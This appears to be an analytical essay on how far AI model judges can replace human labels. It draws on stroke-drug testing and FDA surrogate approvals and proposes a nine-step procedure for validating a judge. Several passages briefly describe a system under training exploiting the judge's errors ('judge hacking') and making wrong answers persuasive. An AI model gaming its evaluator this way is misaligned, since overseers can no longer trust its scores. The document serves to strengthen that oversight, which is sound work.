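A high agreement rate doesn't show how many human labels a judge will save. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead approves five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, each label is as informative as only 1.25. A judge that approves everything is also right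 90 times, but it saves no human labels.

No correction can avoid the limit when developers sample cases at random, use right-or-wrong verdicts and want an unbiased estimate, as the theorem assumes. Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is already optimal under these conditions. The theorem applies to any cheap source of verdicts, including poorly trained human raters. A panel counts as a single judge, so the limit applies to it unless its combined verdict is more accurate than the system it evaluates.

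The limit matters most when a company tests a new system that is better than every available judge. In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, judges giving right-or-wrong verdicts could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two in nearly every case, and often by much less. The exception was when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit is looser for better judges, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could in principle cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

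The theorem often doesn't apply to chatbot preferences, because a system may win only half of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people more than half the time. Even then, the judge can save few human verdicts. If it agrees with people 65 per cent of the time, as AlpacaFarm's first simulated rater did, and both the judge and people prefer each system half the time, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.3. Adding the judge's verdicts is then equivalent to collecting only about 10 per cent more human verdicts.

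### When more verdicts do help

Extra verdicts from one judge help when its errors are mostly random. A developer can check this by running the judge several times on cases that people have also judged. If the repeats often disagree and their majority matches people better than a single verdict does, a few more will help. If the repeats agree with one another but not with people, the developer should spend the money on a better judge or more human reviews. Scannell and Bosley note that drug companies can seldom measure a screen's validity until many of its candidates have reached patients, and that managers find the number of tests easier to measure and report than their validity. AI developers can usually estimate a judge's validity (ρ) from a modest sample of human judgments, so they have less reason to rely on volume.

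More judgments also help when the judge is already good, as the table of success rates shows for a correlation of 0.9. A judge is most likely to be good when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge can run a program to see whether it works. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the system it evaluates, even if the judge couldn't have produced the answers itself.

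Even a weak judge can help decide which conversations people should review. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains a serious failure. Reviewers who read 100 random conversations will find about one failure. If a judge with a correlation of 0.2 ranks 100,000 conversations by how likely they are to contain a failure, and reviewers read the top 100, the model predicts that they will find about 4.6. Raising the correlation to 0.3 would increase that to 8.5. The reviewers catch the judge's false alarms, so these only take up some of their time. But they will still miss any kind of failure that the judge consistently rates as harmless, even if the judge ranks ten times as many conversations.

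## A validation procedure that would catch a failing stand-in

Collecting more verdicts from a judge doesn't reveal the errors it makes every time, so a developer has to look for those errors before relying on it. Stroke researchers and drug regulators have built procedures for catching bad stand-ins, with mixed results.

### Standards for stroke experiments

In 1999 academics and drug companies formed the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) and agreed on standards for testing stroke drugs in animals. The group asked for tests at several doses and delays, in more than one laboratory, with measures of behaviour as well as brain damage. A 2009 revision added requirements such as randomisation and hidden treatment allocation. According to *Oxidative Stress and the Use of Antioxidants in Stroke*, only five of 550 drugs that researchers had reported as effective met the standards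 in full.

NXY-059 seemed to be one of the exceptions. It met every item on the checklist that O'Collins and colleagues used, reduced brain damage in animals by about 43 per cent on average, and helped patients in its first trial, SAINT I. The second trial, SAINT II, enrolled 3,306 patients in 31 countries and, according to NEJM Clinician, found no difference in disability after 90 days.

Savitz (2007), in *A critical appraisal of the NXY-059 neuroprotection studies for acute stroke*, argues that the animal testing had never been strict enough. Several independent academic laboratories had not shown that the drug gave strong protection when treatment started late. The published reports support the complaint about strictness, since only two of nine described randomisation, hidden allocation and blinded assessment, and the weaker studies reported substantially larger benefits. The checklist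 recorded which kinds of experiment researchers had done, but did not establish that those experiments would have exposed a useless drug.

The US National Institutes of Health later funded a harder test, the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN). *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how six laboratories tried six treatments on 2,615 mice and rats, some of them old, obese or hypertensive. A separate centre assigned treatments at random and shipped the drugs in identical vials. Reviewers scored the video recordings without knowing which treatment each animal had received.

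The researchers also decided in advance what would count as failure. *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial to assess treatment candidates for acute ischemic stroke* (2023) explains that they analysed the results after each quarter of the animals and set a lower limit for dropping a treatment and an upper limit for declaring success. To calculate how many animals they needed, they assumed a standard deviation four times that in earlier reports, because results would vary between laboratories.

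SPAN dropped five of the six treatments, although all had looked promising in earlier experiments. Uric acid passed on the main measure, how often an animal turned left or right in a corner, but it showed no benefit on the secondary measures, according to Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023). *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* notes that an earlier trial in patients had also found no overall benefit. NeuroNews International's *Ox-01 neuroprotective candidate selected for evaluation in new US NINDS programme* reports that a US government programme still selected a uric acid drug for possible human testing, based on the SPAN result.

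A second round, SPAN2, tested uric acid again alongside four new candidates. This time the main measure was a set of nine tests of movement and sensation. None of the five passed, according to the American Heart Association's *#ISC26 Closing Main Event reports on SPAN2, I-ACQUIRE, LAIS, LUMOSA, CONCERN, MeVO* (2026). Patrick Lyden, who led both rounds, thinks SPAN may have prevented more failed human trials.

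That is plausible, but a network that rejected every treatment would have almost the same record. SPAN hasn't yet shown that it would pass a drug that works in patients. One possible test case is loberamisal, a drug discussed at the same conference as the SPAN2 results. In a trial of 998 patients, 69.7 per cent of those who took it had an excellent recovery, compared with 56.3 per cent on placebo. If other trials confirm that benefit, testing loberamisal in SPAN would show whether the network can pass an effective drug.

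### Approval for one purpose, and for a limited time

The FDA approves biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological process) for one context of use at a time, a process it calls qualification. For example, it has qualified total kidney volume for choosing trial participants whose polycystic kidney disease is likely to get worse. That decision did not allow drug companies to use smaller kidneys as proof that a drug works, which requires different evidence. Qualification is slow, and few biomarkers have completed it.

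Accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit and requires confirmation later, is quicker. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, entered the market in 2011 after a trial of about 400 women. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA pulls approval of only preterm birth drug* reports that a 2019 follow-up study of more than 1,000 women found no reduction in premature births. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the final decision came only in April 2023. Premature birth was the surrogate for the babies' health. Makena failed because its effect on that surrogate did not hold up in a larger trial, which can happen even with a perfect surrogate.

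The FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. One of two large trials had found a small benefit at the high dose, and the other had found none. Biogen, the manufacturer, had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, but it dropped the drug and ended the trial in 2024 without confirming a benefit.

Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, count 31 cancer drugs that have lost accelerated approval, 25 of them since 2020, and nine non-cancer drugs that have also lost it. Follow-up evidently catches some failures, but only after patients have taken the drugs. In late 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval (AgencyIQ, *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*). The FDA has also become more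 cautious about surrogates in general. In its 2026 draft guidance, it prefers a clinical endpoint "when feasible" (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

Regulators now have to decide what may replace animals. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, starting with antibody drugs, and aimed to make such tests the exception within three to five years. The replacements include computer models and lab-grown human cells. In December 2025 the FDA proposed cutting back long toxicity studies in monkeys for some antibodies. A cell test that agreed perfectly with the monkey tests would be wrong wherever they were wrong, so its makers need to check it against results in people. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't validate a small model judge only against a larger one.

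### Nine steps for a simulated judge

The procedure proposed below adapts these practices to simulated judges. Researchers have tried several of its steps separately, but nobody has shown that the full sequence works.

| Step | A failure it would have caught | How far researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target judgment and context of use | Persona judges that were right more often than the people they imitated | Required for biomarkers, optional for model judges |
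| Set the failure threshold in advance | A calibration that passed with an average error two-thirds the size of the effect | Tried in SPAN, an inference for judges |
| Test known good and known bad cases | Models that rated cheating in a marathon and running it honestly about the same | Tried in small studies |
| Compare the effects of changes | Digital twins that reversed the human sunk-cost effect | Tried with AlpacaFarm and survey experiments |
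| Hold out new kinds of change | The swim test's false alarm on aprepitant | Partly tried |
| Report subgroups and disagreement | Simulated customers that hid an agent's failures with speakers of one dialect | Subgroups tried, shared objections an inference |
| Keep a random human anchor sample during training | Judge hacking on school maths problems | Tried for fixed systems, an inference for training |
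| Retest after any change of model or prompt | Success rates that varied by nearly nine points with the model playing the customer | An inference from such comparisons |
| Fix what triggers a return to people | Makena's years on the market after its failed trial | Tried in drug regulation, an inference for judges |

Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and wants a model to judge whether each new version is safer. The company should first write down whom the judge represents and what it will use the verdicts to decide. For example, the judge might stand in for practising pharmacists who have ten minutes and a reference book, and the company might use it only to compare versions that differ in their instructions. Using the same judge to train the chatbot, or to check answers in another language, would be a different context of use.

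The company should also state whether it needs the judge to resemble pharmacists or to be accurate, because testing accuracy requires cases whose correct answers the company can establish independently.

The failure threshold should depend on the decision the judge will inform. If the company would release a version because it is 3 points safer, it can't use a judge whose estimates of the difference between versions are off by 4 points, however often it agrees with pharmacists about single answers. The company could pass the judge only if the whole confidence interval for its error lies below the threshold, fail it if the whole interval lies above, and otherwise collect more human verdicts. Under this rule, a judge doesn't pass just because a small sample failed to detect an error.

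Developers usually try many prompts for a judge before choosing one, which gives a bad judge many chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 useless prompts has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The final test therefore needs cases that nobody used to choose the prompt.

### Known cases and the miss rate

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes calibrating an AI evaluator much as a chemist calibrates a balance. The tester gives it a verified case, then the same case with one fact changed, each in a fresh conversation. The tester checks for false alarms on the verified case and misses on the altered one.

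In a small pilot with organic chemistry results, ChatGPT initially caught three of five planted errors. It caught the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. In one of those two cases it recognised the error but got the corrected calculation wrong, so testers need to score detection and repair separately. Some of the altered cases changed more than one thing. The pilot is also too small to give a useful miss rate, since two misses in five are compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 85 per cent.

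A simple calculation shows how many cases a developer needs. If a judge misses a share p of bad cases, its chance of catching all of n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A judge that misses 1 per cent of bad cases has a 0.99^299, or 4.95 per cent, chance of catching all 299 in a test, and a judge that misses more has a lower chance. If the company tests the judge on 299 known bad cases and it misses none, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. The company needs 473 cases if it plans to tolerate one miss, and 628 if it plans to tolerate two.

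This result applies only to the kinds of error tested. If all 299 answers contained a wrong dose, the company has learned nothing about answers that omit a dangerous drug interaction. Dividing 299 cases among five kinds of error leaves about 60 of each, and a perfect score on 60 cases shows only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. If the company writes ten versions of each of 30 errors and the judge treats all ten alike, it has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 9.5 per cent.

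The company needs about as many known good answers as bad ones, because a judge that rejected everything would catch all 299 bad ones. The bad answers should include real past failures where possible, since errors that staff invent may be easier to spot.

Even a very low miss rate gives limited protection in training, because a system that tries enough answers will find some that the judge misses.

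### Testing changes and new kinds of change

The company should next collect past changes to the chatbot whose effects on pharmacists' verdicts it has measured. These should include changes that made the chatbot safer, more dangerous, or neither, and the judge has to recognise all three kinds. Getting the direction right for 20 out of 20 helpful or harmful changes would be encouraging, but by the formula above it would only show that the judge's error rate on direction is below 14 per cent.

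The human effects are uncertain too. If pharmacists approve about 70 per cent of answers and the company collects 200 separate verdicts on each version, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 9 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 1,800 verdicts per version. A company with a small budget should therefore begin with changes that had large effects, though this does not test the judge's sensitivity to small effects.

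The company should then hold out one whole kind of change when it calibrates the judge. Suppose it has measured changes to the chatbot's instructions, source documents, answer length and training. It could calibrate the judge on three of these and record the judge's predictions for the fourth before anyone looks at the human verdicts. If it held out individual changes at random instead, every kind would probably appear in both the calibration and test sets, and the test would provide little evidence about new kinds. If the judge fails on the held-out kind, the company still has to put decisions about that kind to pharmacists. Success is weaker evidence, because the next kind of change may be less familiar.

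### Subgroups and disagreement

Li and Wei point out that a surrogate can predict benefit for one group of patients and fail for another, and that researchers rarely check for this. A company should choose the subgroups before looking at the results, because searching through many of them will produce false alarms and false reassurance. For example, after a neutral trial of uric acid in patients, a benefit in a subgroup of only 45 encouraged plans for another trial. SPAN2 later found that uric acid had too little effect in animals.

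Human disagreement needs a separate check, and nobody seems to have standardised one. The company could ask 20 pharmacists to explain their verdicts on each of a few dozen answers, list every objection that at least two of them raised, and count how many the judge also found. This would expose a judge that correctly predicts an 18 to 2 split but misses the objections behind the two dissenting verdicts.

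### Checks after the judge is in use

During training, pharmacists should keep reviewing a random sample of the chatbot's *current* answers. Suppose that at the start the judge approves, but pharmacists reject, 5 per cent of all answers. A sample of 200 should contain about ten such answers. If the company pauses training whenever a sample contains 18 or more, about 1 per cent of samples will cause a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, there is about a 70 per cent chance that one sample will trigger the pause, and about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of two will. Some of the sample should go to reviewers with more time or an answer key, because training can make wrong answers persuasive to people as well as to the judge.

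The company needs to test the judge again whenever the model or prompt changes. It can first run the changed judge on old cases with saved human verdicts, which costs almost nothing and will expose a large fault. It also needs some fresh cases, because the old ones may have influenced the new prompt. If a supplier can alter or retire the model without warning, the company may prefer an open-weight judge that it can keep unchanged.

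The company should also write down what will make it return to human reviewers, how quickly, and who decides. The Makena case supports making suspension automatic, so that nobody has to win a long dispute while the failed judge stays in use. The aducanumab case supports a short deadline. The 2022 reform suggests that human checking should also be under way before anyone relies on the judge. A company could let the judge's approval lapse after three months unless new human verdicts support it.

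### What common checks leave out

Most developers who check a model judge report how well it agrees with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human scores are often too inconsistent to establish such agreement. It gives the example of SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries whose original raters compared five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies asked models to rate one summary at a time or choose between two, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes defined fluency differently. It is then unclear which human judgment a model has reproduced, even if its scores correlate highly with the human ones.

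In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a better check, the alternative annotator test. It requires at least three human annotators. The researcher leaves out each one in turn and checks whether the model or that person better matches the others, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins this comparison for at least half of the annotators. Human disagreement sets the standard, so a developer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary agreement score. The test also needs only a modest number of cases.

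But a model can pass by giving only majority opinions. Suppose each annotator independently gives the majority answer 80 per cent of the time. Two annotators will agree on 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always gives the majority answer will agree with each of them on 80 per cent. The model therefore scores higher than every human annotator. The test also uses a fixed set of cases, so it doesn't show whether the judge can measure the effect of a change or stay accurate when a model is trained against it.

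Judge reporting cards address a different problem, which is that developers often don't describe what they did. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for anyone using a model judge. They cover topics including the context of use, the model's version, hard cases, changes made after tuning, and plans for maintaining or retiring the evaluation. The answers would help an outsider find many of the faults described above and would supply much of the written record that the nine steps require.

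The cards set no pass mark, though, so a developer can answer every question honestly and still use a judge that fails. NXY-059 is a warning against treating a completed checklist as evidence that a stand-in works. Cards are most useful when a developer fills in the limits and planned tests beforehand and reports the results afterwards, including the failures.

### Cost, and whether people would pass

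Testing 20 past changes with 200 human verdicts on each version would take 8,000 verdicts. At about 30 cents a verdict, the price of AlpacaFarm's human raters, this would cost $2,400. If a pharmacist charged $20 a verdict, it would cost $160,000. A company that has already measured its past changes can reuse those results, but it still has to pay for verdicts on new kinds of change and for the anchor sample.

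Validating a judge makes no sense for a single decision, because the company could compare two versions directly with 400 human verdicts. The 8,000-verdict test saves human verdicts only after about 20 such comparisons, or more if the company keeps collecting an anchor sample. Validation is easier to justify when a mistake is expensive. The neuroscientist Malcolm Macleod estimated that human trials of SPAN's six treatments would have cost about $300 million, while Fierce Biotech's *To help drugs withstand the 'white hot heat' of human trials* gives SPAN's budget as $500,000 a year. When a simulated judgment affects only which idea a team tries next, a few dozen human checks may be enough.

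A defender of model judges can object that people would fail some of these tests too. Pharmacists miss errors, contradict one another and get tired, and few groups of reviewers would catch all 299 dangerous answers. The objection is sound against any procedure that requires a perfect score from the model without testing people, so people should take the same tests. If pharmacists miss 6 per cent of the known bad answers and the model misses 2 per cent, returning to pharmacists would make the chatbot less safe, at least for errors of that kind.

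The objection is weaker when the judge is supposed to represent people, because their mistakes are then part of the judgment it is meant to match. Training can also exploit one model's errors more easily than those of many reviewers, who tend to miss different things. If people and the model both fail a test, the company shouldn't automatically return to people. It may have to narrow the chatbot's use, give reviewers better tools, or wait for a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

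The table applies the procedure to common uses of simulated judgment. The recommendations are inferences from the evidence on each use. A judge that passed the relevant tests could justify moving a use up the table.

| Use | Recommendation | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding weak ideas before a human test | Replace | People test the surviving ideas |
| Ranking training methods in development | Replace | Past rankings match human ones for similar systems |
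| Checking answers that are easy to verify | Replace | The judge is more accurate than available reviewers on known cases |
| Comparing small changes of a familiar kind | Replace | Past effects match, and human spot checks continue |
| Estimating how often people approve of a system | Supplement | A random anchor sample corrects the average |
| Choosing which conversations people should read | Supplement | People also read some conversations at random |
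| Testing agents with simulated customers | Supplement | Real users from each important subgroup try the agent too |
| Rewarding a system during training | Supplement | People review current answers, and a set limit stops training |
| Comparing oversight methods | Supplement | Human judges confirm the main result |
| Predicting which arguments will mislead reviewers | Do not use alone | Models and people often make different mistakes |
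| Approving a new kind of system that people have not assessed | Do not use alone | No human results exist to validate the judge |
| Voting or giving consent for a citizen | Do not use | Predicting an opinion doesn't give anyone authority to act on it |
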